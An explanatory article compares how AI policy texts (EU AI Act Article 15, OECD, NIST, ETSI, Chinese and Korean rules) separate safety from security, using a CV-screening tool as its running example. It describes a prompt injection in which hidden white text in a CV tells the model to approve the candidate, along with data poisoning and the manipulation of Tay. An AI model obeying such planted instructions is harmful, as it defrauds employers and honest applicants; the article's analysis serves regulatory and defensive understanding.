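# Safety and security requirements for AI systems: performing as intended and resisting compromise

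## What policy documents mean by a safe and a secure AI system

Safety and security requirements for AI are the rules, standards and published principles that set out how an AI system must behave and what it must withstand. A safe system performs as intended without causing unintended harm, and a secure system resists compromise by people or programs without permission to read, change or direct it. Governments, standards bodies and companies have been writing these requirements since the late 2010s, for products as varied as medical scanners, cars and chatbots. Some are legally binding, but many are voluntary. Most use the words "safe" and "secure", but with different meanings.

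*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) compared the principles in 36 prominent statements on AI from governments, international organisations, companies and campaign groups. Safety and security was a recurring theme, found in 29 of the 36 documents (81%). Safety appeared as a principle in 61% of the documents and security in 67%. Far fewer included the more detailed principles of security by design (8%), which means building protection in from the start, and predictability (11%), which means that a system's outputs should be consistent with its inputs.

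The survey defines safety as the proper internal functioning of a system and the avoidance of unintended harm, and security as resistance to external threats. It calls a system with both properties "reliable".

Of the 29 documents that had the theme, 22 called for safety and 24 for security, so between 17 and 22 must have called for both. That means 14 to 19 of the full 36 left out at least one of the two. The sample was a selection of prominent texts, not a random draw, and the percentages count whether a document mentions an idea, not how much it says about it. Still, a reader who assumes that a set of AI principles calls for both safety and security will quite often be wrong.

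### A system that sorts job applications

A company might build a recruitment tool on a general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots. An employer enters the requirements for a vacancy, such as two years of bookkeeping and a payroll certificate. The tool extracts the text of each CV, sends it to the model with the requirements and some instructions, and returns the label "meets the stated requirements" or "does not". A recruiter then reviews the applications with the favourable label.

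In the EU's terms, the company that develops the tool and places it on the market is the *provider*, and the employer that uses it under its own authority is the *deployer*. The distinction matters because the two know and control different things. The *intended purpose* is the use the provider specifies for the tool, including its context and conditions. For this tool, that might be sorting English-language CVs for office jobs, with a recruiter checking the results. An employer that uses the tool for annual staff appraisals is outside the intended purpose and can learn little from the provider's test results.

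The tool is built on a model, which is made up of learned numbers called *weights*. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's controls. The provider may hold the weights or rent access to a model that another company runs. If it rents access, the other company is largely responsible for guarding the weights.

Suppose an applicant sends a two-column CV, with certificates they hold on the left and courses still under way on the right. The text extraction runs straight across the page and mixes the two, so the model credits the applicant with a payroll certificate they are still studying for, and the tool returns "meets the stated requirements". The tool failed at its job because the input looked unusual, without anyone trying to cheat. This is a failure of safety as Fjeld and colleagues use the word. It is also a failure of *robustness*, which is how well performance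 holds when inputs or conditions differ from those of normal testing.

A different applicant, with no certificate and no course under way, adds an instruction to approve this candidate to the CV, in white text on the white background. A human reader cannot see it, but the text extraction picks it up and passes it to the model. The tool returns "meets the stated requirements". This is a security failure because the applicant was permitted to supply facts to the tool but not to direct it.

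The two outputs are identical, so neither a recruiter who sees only the label nor an auditor who counts wrong labels can tell an honest two-column CV from a rigged one. The two problems need largely different fixes, though. Better text extraction would fix the column problem but would, if anything, reproduce the white text more accurately.

Security specialists usually divide compromise into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this scheme to AI. *Confidentiality* means that people without permission cannot get restricted information. For the recruitment tool, this covers the applicants' CVs, the provider's instructions to the model, and any private records in the training data, which models can memorise and attackers can sometimes extract. A system has *integrity*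 when it performs its intended function free from unauthorised manipulation, and data have integrity when nobody has altered them without permission. The white text attacks the system's integrity, while adding doctored examples to the training data attacks the integrity of the data and, through the data, of the system. *Availability* means that authorised users can use the system when they need it. Someone who floods the tool with thousands of dummy applications on the closing date attacks availability, as does someone who corrupts the training data so badly that the resulting model is useless.

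### Three definitions side by side

The survey describes a pattern across many texts, but someone who must meet a requirement has to work from a particular text. Later rules repeatedly draw on three of these texts.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory panel, wrote in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and with regard to the system's social environment. The guidelines cover safety and security under one heading, "technical robustness and safety", along with accuracy, reliability and fallback plans.

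The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The relevant principle here is *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system, with separate entries for "valid and reliable", "safe" and "secure and resilient". NIST is now revising the framework, so its wording may change. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collects the definitions that NIST uses for each term, several of them borrowed from international standards.

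| | Safe | Secure | Robust | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's expert group | Does what it should without harming living beings or the environment | Protects data, model and infrastructure against attack | The umbrella term, technical and social | Works properly across a range of inputs and situations |
| OECD | Poses no unreasonable safety risk | Poses no unreasonable security risk | Withstands or overcomes adverse conditions, digital security risks included | Absent from the principle |
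| NIST | Does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Keeps confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use | Maintains its level of performance in varied circumstances | Performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions |

Policy documents use "robust" and "reliable" in different ways. The expert group's definition of "reliable" is nearly the same as NIST's definition of "robust". The OECD's definition of robustness includes a good part of security. Fjeld and colleagues used "reliable" to cover both safety and security, which doesn't match the other three documents' usage. A buyer who copies "robust and reliable" into a contract from one of these texts and hires a tester who works from another will pay for the wrong tests.

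NIST's definition of "safe" gives the oddest result for the recruitment tool, which still counts as "safe" despite the two-column mistake. Wrongly shortlisting a bookkeeper endangers nobody's life or health, and it is hard to see a threat to property or the environment. The mistake belongs under "valid and reliable", where validity means fitness for the specific use. So does the reverse error, when the tool rejects a qualified person because of a CV's layout, even though that person has lost a chance at a job. An assessor who checks only NIST's safety entry could therefore pass a tool that misreads half of all CVs. The problem is less the framework than quoting one entry alone, since NIST meant the entries to work together. Some concern with harm also reappears under robustness. According to a summary by the law firm Metaverse Law, *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s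 AI Risk Management Framework*, a robust system should also perform in ways that minimise potential harm to people in unexpected settings.

NIST's definition of security is the most exact of the three, because a tester can check confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. The definition covers "unauthorized access and use", and the hidden text in the CV counts as unauthorized use, even though the applicant had authorized access because the employer invited the CV. Anyone who takes the definition to cover only passwords and break-ins will miss this attack.

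The OECD's principle is the broadest. Throughout its life, a system should function appropriately under normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. Two-column CVs are normal use, and hiding instructions in a CV is surely foreseeable misuse by now, so the principle covers both failures without anyone having to label them as safety or security problems. The 2019 version mentioned only unreasonable safety risk, and the revision added security risk. The current text also calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely retire a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Where technically feasible, it also calls for mechanisms that bolster the integrity of information while respecting freedom of expression, which goes well beyond what most engineers would call safety.

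The principle's breadth makes it vague. It has no list of protected properties and no measure of "appropriately". For "unreasonable", the OECD points to consumer-protection and similar laws that already identify unreasonable safety risks, and leaves governments to determine how far those laws apply to AI. The accompanying explanation is more practical. It recommends managing risks at every phase of the system's life and keeping records of the data's characteristics, such as where the data came from and how they were cleaned, though not necessarily the data themselves. For the recruitment tool, such records could show whether the provider had included two-column CVs in the data.

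The expert group's version falls between the two. It combines performance and harm in one idea of safety, names the targets of attack, and includes a fallback plan, which is a concrete thing to ask for. For example, the tool might pass any CV it cannot parse to a person. But the group gave no thresholds, and its safety wording, like NIST's, focuses on bodily and environmental harm. Other parts of the guidelines, such as those on fairness, would have to cover an unfair rejection.

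### When one word covers both

The distinction is harder to express in languages that use one word for both safety and security. Qi and colleagues point out that Chinese uses *anquan* for both and Russian uses *bezopasnost*. German *Sicherheit* also covers both. A translator working on a Chinese requirement that a recruitment tool be *anquan* has to choose an English word, and the choice affects what the provider tests. An English-speaking provider would probably test unusual layouts if the requirement said "safe" and look for hidden text if it said "secure". Translation from English into these languages merges the two duties, and a reader may take "safe and secure" for mere emphasis.

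The German word *Sicherheit* can mean either safety or security, but drafters can avoid the ambiguity by using compounds. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its German version uses *Cybersicherheit*, which cannot be mistaken for protection against accidents. Elsewhere, the German text uses *Sicherheit* for both product safety and national security, so readers have to infer the meaning from context.

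When American officials considered sharing nuclear know-how with other countries, they often found safety techniques easier to share than security techniques, because explaining how a weapon is guarded can reveal how to get at it. They therefore had to make the distinction explicit in languages that use one word for both. Qi and colleagues expect similar confusion over AI. The United States might propose an agreement on "AI safety" that it intends to cover security too, and this might surprise its counterparts, since other fields have held separate talks on the two.

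English speakers blur the line between safety and security even when no translation is involved. Much of the AI field uses "safety" as an umbrella term. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) notes that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 counts malicious use among its safety risks and refers to keeping AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". The paper traces this usage to the field's early worry about very powerful future systems, when "safety" meant protecting humanity from the machine, whatever the cause. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) still uses the term broadly. Its "safety" agenda devotes a chapter to trustworthy, secure and reliable systems, and lists secure infrastructure for evaluations under risk assessment. Some security researchers instead treat safety as a branch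 of security. Rules for the most capable models use "safety" more narrowly, to mean preventing severe harm.

Research papers also use "safety" and "security" in different senses. Probasco and colleagues searched some 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms connected with trustworthy AI, then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each term. Around half of the "safety" papers used the word roughly as NIST does. The rest were about using AI to make something else safer, such as a building site or a factory. Of the 50 "security" papers, about half applied AI to security problems, usually in computer networks, and another eight mentioned security only in passing, for example citing food security as a reason to monitor crops. That leaves perhaps 17 papers about the security of an AI system. Fifty highly cited papers from one year are a small sample for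 estimating percentages, but a provider who cites research to support a claim of "AI security" may be citing work on using AI to protect other systems, not on protecting the AI system itself.

The medical device industry suggests that the distinction between safety and security matters even when everyone means well. Manufacturers in the United States already had to follow a risk management framework for device safety. But in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they explicitly considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress passed legislation requiring them to. Qi and colleagues, who give this example, see the same neglect in AI. They searched Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, but never in reference to the model's own security. These counts are decent evidence of what the engineers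 had in mind when they wrote the report, but only crude evidence about the engineering.

Research funding is also divided between safety and security. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded that work under a separate programme. A problem that each funder believes to be the other's responsibility could easily go unfunded.

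### Drawing the line by intent

The most common way to distinguish safety from security is by whether the harm is intentional. Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as a system's property of withstanding intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations while maintaining confidentiality, integrity and availability. In their scheme, a security problem requires an asset worth having, an adversary who wants it, and a weakness the adversary can use.

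They justify the split between safety and security with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch accidental damage, she appends a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message by a public rule. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives, and if the numbers differ, he knows that noise has corrupted something. But an attacker, Eve, can change the message, calculate a new checksum for it, and send both, and Bob's check will pass. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key as well as on the message, so Eve cannot produce a matching code without the key. The checksum works well against noise but gives no protection against Eve. The best argument for keeping two words is that evidence that a system copes with accidents can tell us nothing about whether it resists attackers.

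Their medical case shows how the test works. If an AI system misclassifies an X-ray because of an artefact in the image, such as a stray mark unrelated to the patient, that is a safety failure because nobody intended it. If an attacker poisons the training data, altering the examples the system learns from in order to skew its diagnoses, that is a security failure. Intent clearly separates these cases because each description includes the cause, but a radiologist sees only the wrong diagnosis. Intent therefore works well for classifying an incident after an investigation, but poorly for deciding whether to call the image-processing team or the security team when the error is first noticed.

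Qi and colleagues use two criteria to distinguish safety from security, while Lin and colleagues use one. The first is what needs protecting, since safety protects the outside world from the system and security protects the system from the outside world. The second is whether there is an adversary. The two criteria usually agree, but they can conflict, for instance when a criminal gets help from a chatbot that its provider never trained to refuse such requests. By the first criterion this is a safety problem, because the harm falls on the outside world and nobody has broken into the system or altered it. By the second it is a security problem, because there is clearly an adversary. Using both criteria at least shows why such a case is hard to classify.

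Qi and colleagues discuss Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, as a hard case. Users sent it offensive messages, and within a day it was posting its own. If the distinction depends on what is being protected, Tay is both a safety matter, because its posts offended readers, and a security matter, because users compromised its integrity by manipulating it. Asking whether there was an adversary does not settle the question either. The inputs were hostile, but casual users may supply hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and Qi and colleagues concede that such behaviour falls in a grey area. More evidence would probably not help, because even after interviewing every user, one would still have to decide whether a prank is an attack.

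Permission is often easier to establish than motive, because the people who run a system can write down in advance what is allowed. The provider of the recruitment tool can state that applicants may submit facts about themselves but may not give the model instructions. The white text then breaches security whether its author is a fraudster or a student trying a trick from an internet forum. Considering permission also clarifies what is unresolved about Tay. Microsoft had invited the public to talk to the bot, but it is an open question whether that invitation included reshaping what it said.

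Checking whether each act was permitted does not catch every case. An applicant might discover the two-column flaw and use it on purpose, even though every statement in the CV is true. Applicants may choose their own layout, so only the intent is wrong. Lin and colleagues describe the general case, in which a safety flaw becomes a security risk.

The case also shows why classifying a problem as safety or security changes the engineering. Accidents happen with some frequency, and Qi and colleagues describe the usual approach to safety as minimising an average. The designer chooses the system's settings θ to make E[ℓ(θ, x)] as small as possible, where x is an input drawn from those the system is likely to meet, ℓ is the cost of its error on that input, and E is the average over all such inputs. An adversary does not draw inputs at random, so security is a *minimax* problem: choose θ to make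 the largest value of ℓ(θ, a) as small as possible, where a ranges over everything the attacker can do. A disastrous error that is rare enough to barely change the average still counts in full towards this maximum.

Suppose that one CV in a thousand has the troublesome layout and that an employer receives 5,000 applications a year. The provider can expect about five mistakes a year and may reasonably decide that a recruiter's check will catch them. Then someone posts the layout online as a template that gets past the filter. The tool hasn't changed, and its average performance on last year's applications is still excellent. But the one-in-a-thousand rate came from applicants who had no reason to choose that layout, so the provider can't use it to predict how many will choose the layout now. Qi and colleagues similarly argue that a failure that would occur by accident once in a million times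 may be one that an attacker can trigger every time.

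## Which rules apply to an AI system, and what they require

The law partly determines whether the provider of the recruitment tool must plan for applicants who cheat as well as for the average applicant. No single text governs every AI system. To find its duties, a company has to establish what the system is for, where it will sell the system, whether the law treats the company as a provider or a deployer, and whether a given text is legally binding.

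### Finding the rules

The strictest rules depend on what an AI system is used for, not on the technique behind it. The EU AI Act reserves its detailed requirements for *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a field listed in Annex III of the Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education, migration, biometrics and access to essential services among these fields. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, provided that the product needs an assessment by an outside body. If a company built a CV filter and a spelling checker for job adverts on the same language model, only the CV filter would have to meet the detailed requirements.

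The law firm Cooley explains that the EU AI Act applies to providers, deployers, importers and distributors that place AI on the EU market, wherever they are based. A Canadian company that sells its CV filter to an employer in Lyon therefore has to comply.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to screen CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets out what the chatbot's original provider must then give the employer: technical documentation, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can easily add that line to its terms,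 and the employer would then have a provider's duties without knowing the system as well as the original provider does.

A company that builds its product on someone else's model must have a written agreement with the model's supplier that specifies the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from this duty, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are open source. Since the amendment, authorities can fine companies that break either duty. The supplier may also face extra rules if its model is among the most capable, but those rules apply to the model, not the CV filter.

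The wording of a text may not show whether it is legally binding, because laws, standards and voluntary codes all use "shall". The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) defines "shall" as marking a requirement "for the voluntary Code". An organisation that ignores such a requirement does not break the law by doing so, but it cannot honestly claim to follow the code. Voluntary texts can still have legal effects. A customer can write one into a contract, so a provider should read its contracts as well as the legislation. Following a voluntary text can also bring a legal advantage, as it does with harmonised standards under EU law.

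### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 is the central text for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* page prints its five paragraphs below a short summary, which the Commission warns is not legally binding. The summary omits a qualification in the law, which requires measures to prevent data poisoning and similar attacks only "where appropriate".

The article uses the word "safe" only in "fail-safe", but most of its wording still fairly clearly concerns either performing as intended or resisting compromise.

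| Wording | Half of the requirement | In the recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| "accuracy" (paragraphs 1 and 3) | Performing as intended | How often the label is right |
| "robustness" and "errors, faults or inconsistencies" (1 and 4) | Performing as intended | Two-column CVs, or a failed connection to the model |
| "feedback loops" (4) | Performing as intended | Retraining on choices that the tool itself influenced |
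| "cybersecurity" and "unauthorised third parties" (1 and 5) | Resisting compromise | White text in a CV |
| "data poisoning", "model poisoning", "adversarial examples" and "confidentiality attacks" (5) | Resisting compromise | Doctored training data, a tampered model, a crafted CV, or theft of applicants' details |
| "model flaws" (5) | Both | A weakness that some applicants stumble on and others exploit |
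| "perform consistently" throughout the lifecycle (1) | Both | Results after each update of the model |

This list mostly omits harm to people. Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider can therefore have excellent evidence under Article 15 that its tool works and resists attack without having shown that the tool avoids unintended harm.

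**Paragraph 1** requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life, but it sets no numerical level for any of them. Article 8 provides some guidance by requiring providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. If the recruitment tool labels 95% of CVs correctly, an employer with 5,000 applications a year would still get 250 wrong labels. The Act does not specify whether that is appropriate, so the provider has to choose a level and be ready to defend it.

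The appliedAI Institute, which publishes guidance for engineers, points out in *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* that the Act does not clearly define these three terms either. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, which they think earlier work on the Act had neglected.

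The appliedAI Institute suggests engineering practices that support each paragraph. One practice for paragraph 1 is to run the system in a *container*, a sealed package that gives software the same environment on every machine. This helps with consistency, but a tool that misreads two-column CVs will still misread them in a container, so its performance still needs to be measured.

**Paragraph 2** requires the Commission, rather than the provider, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and other relevant performance metrics, working with bodies that specialise in measurement. It does not mention cybersecurity by name. "Other relevant performance metrics" could perhaps include a measure of resistance to attack, but a provider cannot count on an official benchmark for it. European standards bodies are also drafting standards that should supply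 more detail.

**Paragraph 3** requires the provider to declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics it used, in the instructions for use. An employer can then compare the declared figure with its own results, and an authority can ask for the tests behind it. The paragraph covers only accuracy, but Article 13, on information for deployers, also requires the instructions to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect.

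**Paragraph 4** requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Taken literally, this is much stricter than "appropriate", because a provider can nearly always make a system more resilient with more effort or expense. It is probably sensible to read paragraph 1 as setting the required level and paragraph 4 as identifying where the provider should look for problems, particularly where the system interacts with people or other systems. In the recruitment tool, one such place is the handover from the text extraction program to the model, where the error with the two-column CV arises.

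The measures must be both technical, such as a second extraction program that checks the first, and organisational, such as a rule that a recruiter reads every CV on which the two programs disagree. The law lists backups and fail-safe plans as optional ways to achieve robustness.

Providers of systems that continue to learn after they reach the market have an extra duty to deal with *feedback loops*, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs. If the tool wrongly rejects many two-column CVs, for example, the provider might retrain it on the applicants whom recruiters went on to interview. Recruiters see only the applications with the favourable label, so they will interview hardly any applicants with two-column CVs. The retrained tool may then learn to associate such CVs with weak candidates and reject even more of them. The provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as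 possible. The duty does not cover a tool with fixed weights. It is less clear whether it applies when a provider leaves the weights alone for a year and then retrains the tool on the year's results, which creates the same loop more slowly.

Paragraph 5 covers security. Systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The applicant with the white text fits this description well enough. A recruiter who alters the tool's settings to help a friend is a harder case, because an employee of the deployer is not obviously a third party. Someone who copies the applicants' details without changing anything falls outside the opening sentence, and only the later reference to confidentiality covers this attack.

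That reference comes in a list of AI-specific threats against which the provider must take measures where appropriate. The list does not include prompt injection, which means planting instructions in what a language model reads. The nearest entry is adversarial examples, which the paragraph describes as inputs designed to make the model err. This would cover the white text, as well as any input an applicant deliberately designs to exploit the two-column flaw.

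The measures have to cover preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling for attacks, all of which the paragraph lists. A filter that strips white text from CVs only helps with prevention. If an applicant finds a way round it, the provider also needs a way to detect this, such as regularly comparing favourable labels with the CVs as a person would see them, and a way to correct the decisions the attack affected.

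### What the 2026 amendment changed

Article 15 is law, but as of December 2026 no provider has to comply with it yet. The European Union postponed the high-risk requirements because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III fields, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of a regulated product. Many older guides still give August 2026 as the date. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current wording, with additions and deletions marked.

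The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product is high-risk. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property. AI that solely serves convenience, efficiency, user assistance or similar purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify. For example, lift software that detects a person in the doorway would be a safety component, but software that sends cars to the busiest floors normally would not.

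However, an AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies as a safety component whatever its purpose. The dispatching software, for example, would qualify if a fault in it could make a car move with its doors open. Classifying a system therefore requires an analysis of what could go wrong as well as the provider's description of its purpose.

Under another change, the need for an outside assessment no longer makes a product's AI high-risk if the assessment is required only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as possible radio interference.

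Most of the AI Act, including Article 15, no longer applies directly to AI in machines such as factory robots. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on those under the AI Act. A robot maker will therefore probably have much the same duties as before, but under the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act.

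For other regulated products, the Commission can waive particular requirements, including those in Article 15, where the law governing the product gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify when this applies, so makers of medical devices cannot yet be sure which parts of Article 15 they will have to meet.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. After a significant change, the system must meet all the requirements, including the conformity assessment. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The rule is harder to apply to software built on a language model than to a lift, whose design may stay fixed for a decade.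 The model may change several times a year, and the regulation does not explain how much change is significant.

### Meeting the security duty through the Cyber Resilience Act

Complying with another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, can satisfy part of Article 15. That law sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, which covers most hardware and software on the EU market. As adopted, its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 starts to apply to the Annex III fields, so providers can prepare for both at once.

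Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. Both the product and the manufacturer's processes, such as those for handling newly reported vulnerabilities, must meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. The manufacturer must also show in its EU declaration of conformity, the document in which it takes legal responsibility for the product, that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. The 2026 amendment copied this rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3) to make it easier to find.

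The cybersecurity pass in Article 42(3) depends on the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. In the preamble to the amendment, the European Union explains that the pass extends only as far as the declaration covers Article 15's requirements, a limit that is easy to miss when reading Article 42(3) alone. Suppose the provider of the recruitment tool declares that it encrypts its data, controls access and issues updates promptly. If the provider never considered hidden instructions in CVs, the declaration omits the tool's greatest weakness, and the provider should not expect the pass to cover it.

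This deemed compliance does not extend to accuracy or robustness, so the provider would still have to deal with two-column CVs under Article 15 itself. It is also limited to products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act. A program that the employer installs on its own computers is covered, but a tool that exists only as a website may well not be, in which case its provider has to show compliance with paragraph 5 directly.

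### The European standard and the British code

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its government published the voluntary code of practice in January 2025, after 80% of respondents to a consultation endorsed the plan. The government submitted the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis for an international standard. ETSI issued a technical specification that April and a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

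A European standard does not have the force of law. EU law gives a presumption of compliance only to harmonised standards, and this standard does not appear to be one. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. A provider can use the standard to organise its security work and reassure customers, but following it does not establish compliance with Article 15.

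The British and European texts have the same 13 principles, which run from design to the disposal of old models and data, and much of the same wording. The UK government promised to update its code to mirror the ETSI version, but as of May 2026 the page for its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) showed no update since the original publication. The ETSI text is probably the better one to cite, because it is newer and has a companion document on how to assess conformance.

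Both texts define AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, but they impose duties that go beyond that definition. For example, developers and operators must design systems to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. Withstanding the last two is part of performing as intended. If a company gives the standard only to its security team, it may therefore fail to test unexpected inputs such as the two-column CV.

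The standard also requires developers and system operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, which is particularly useful for anything built on a rented model. The provider of the recruitment tool must run its own tests rather than just repeat the model company's published scores. Developers must also test everything they release as part of a security assessment, though the standard only recommends that the testers be independent.

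ETSI divides the people around a system into developers, system operators, data custodians, end-users and "affected entities". Developers can be providers under the EU AI Act, and system operators can be deployers. The definition of affected entities covers individuals who are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their outputs. A rejected job applicant surely is directly affected, so the definition seems to leave applicants out. Applicants aren't end-users either, because they don't use the tool. The "not", which also appears in the British code, may be a drafting slip. This wording matters in practice because the standard recommends helping end-users and affected entities after a security incident. A contract that relies on the standard should mention applicants separately.

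### The American draft

In the United States, NIST is adapting its voluntary cybersecurity framework to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2025 and invited comments until the end of January. NIST planned to follow it with a fuller public draft in 2026. In mid-November 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST has also replaced "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", almost throughout the page, but the draft keeps its original title, so finding the document may require searching for both names.

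The draft profile has three focus areas, and only "Secure" is about protecting AI systems. The Inside Privacy blog's examples of what that area covers include power grids that use AI to balance loads. The other two areas cover using AI for cyber defence and resisting attackers who use AI. A supplier that claims to follow the profile may be referring to its use of AI to catch intruders, so a buyer should ask which area the claim concerns. Probasco and colleagues found the same ambiguity in research papers on "security".

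Like the framework it is based on, the profile lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve rather than setting a test that an AI system can pass or fail. One outcome in the framework is that the organisation keeps an inventory of its software, services and systems. The profile would help an employer decide how much priority to give that outcome when the software includes AI. This is useful for managing a security programme but much less useful for judging a single CV filter. NIST is separately developing more detailed sets of security controls for AI systems, which may be more useful to engineers. Neither document binds a private company unless a contract or another rule requires the company to follow it.

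### The Chinese standards

China's main standard in this area is GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets basic *anquan* requirements for generative AI services. Its title again shows how hard *anquan* is to translate. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown's CSET, uses "safety", but CSET notes that an earlier Chinese draft had "security" in its own English title.

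The "T" in "GB/T" marks a standard as recommended, not mandatory. In practice it has more influence than "recommended" suggests, because China has also had binding rules on generative AI services since 2023, and a standard gives regulators and companies a description of how to comply. A foreign provider that treats the standard as optional is taking a risk.

The standard covers services that generate text, images, audio, video and other content for the public. A companion standard on training data for generative models came into force on the same day and has some of the most concrete duties in any of these texts. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standard*, developers should protect training data with identity checks, access control, encryption and backups, and have an emergency procedure for data security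 incidents. An assessor can check each of these without deciding what "appropriate" means. But these clearer duties have a narrower aim, and a model trained on encrypted, backed-up data can still obey instructions hidden in white text.

### The Korean law

South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Its general definitions do not include one for a safe or secure system. The central term is "high-impact" AI, which means systems that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights in fields the Act lists, such as hiring.

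A company that offers high-impact AI must, among other things, draw up and carry out a risk management plan, arrange for people to supervise the system, and keep records of what it did to make the system safe and reliable. As in the EU, the law does not specify the required level of performance. The Act also recognises the people a system affects, who would clearly include a rejected applicant. The government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year, so there has been little enforcement to show how strictly it will interpret these duties.

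### Classifying the recruitment tool

In the EU, the recruitment tool is almost certainly high-risk. Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, and specifically lists analysing and filtering job applications, which this tool does. The tool does not have to be a safety component, because it qualifies as high-risk through its field of use.

The provider's best counter-argument would be Article 6(3), which exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they only carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. But the recruiter reviews only the applications with the favourable label, so the tool in effect decides the others, which weakens any claim that it merely sorts and a recruiter decides. The exemption is also never available to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects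 such as their performance at work. Judging from a CV whether a person is qualified for a job very probably counts as profiling. A provider that claimed the exemption anyway would have to document its reasoning before selling the tool, register the tool in an EU database, and show authorities the reasoning on request.

The company that sells the tool is its provider, so if it rents the language model from a supplier, it needs the written agreement with that supplier. If the company makes the model itself, the tool will generally come under the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

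Different rules apply if the company sells the tool outside the EU. In South Korea, the tool would be high-impact because it is for hiring. In Britain and the United States, neither the ETSI standard nor the NIST draft binds the company by itself, but other laws still apply, such as those on discrimination and data protection. The main Chinese standard probably does not apply, because the tool gives an employer a label and does not generate content for the public. That would change if the company added a chatbot to answer applicants' questions.

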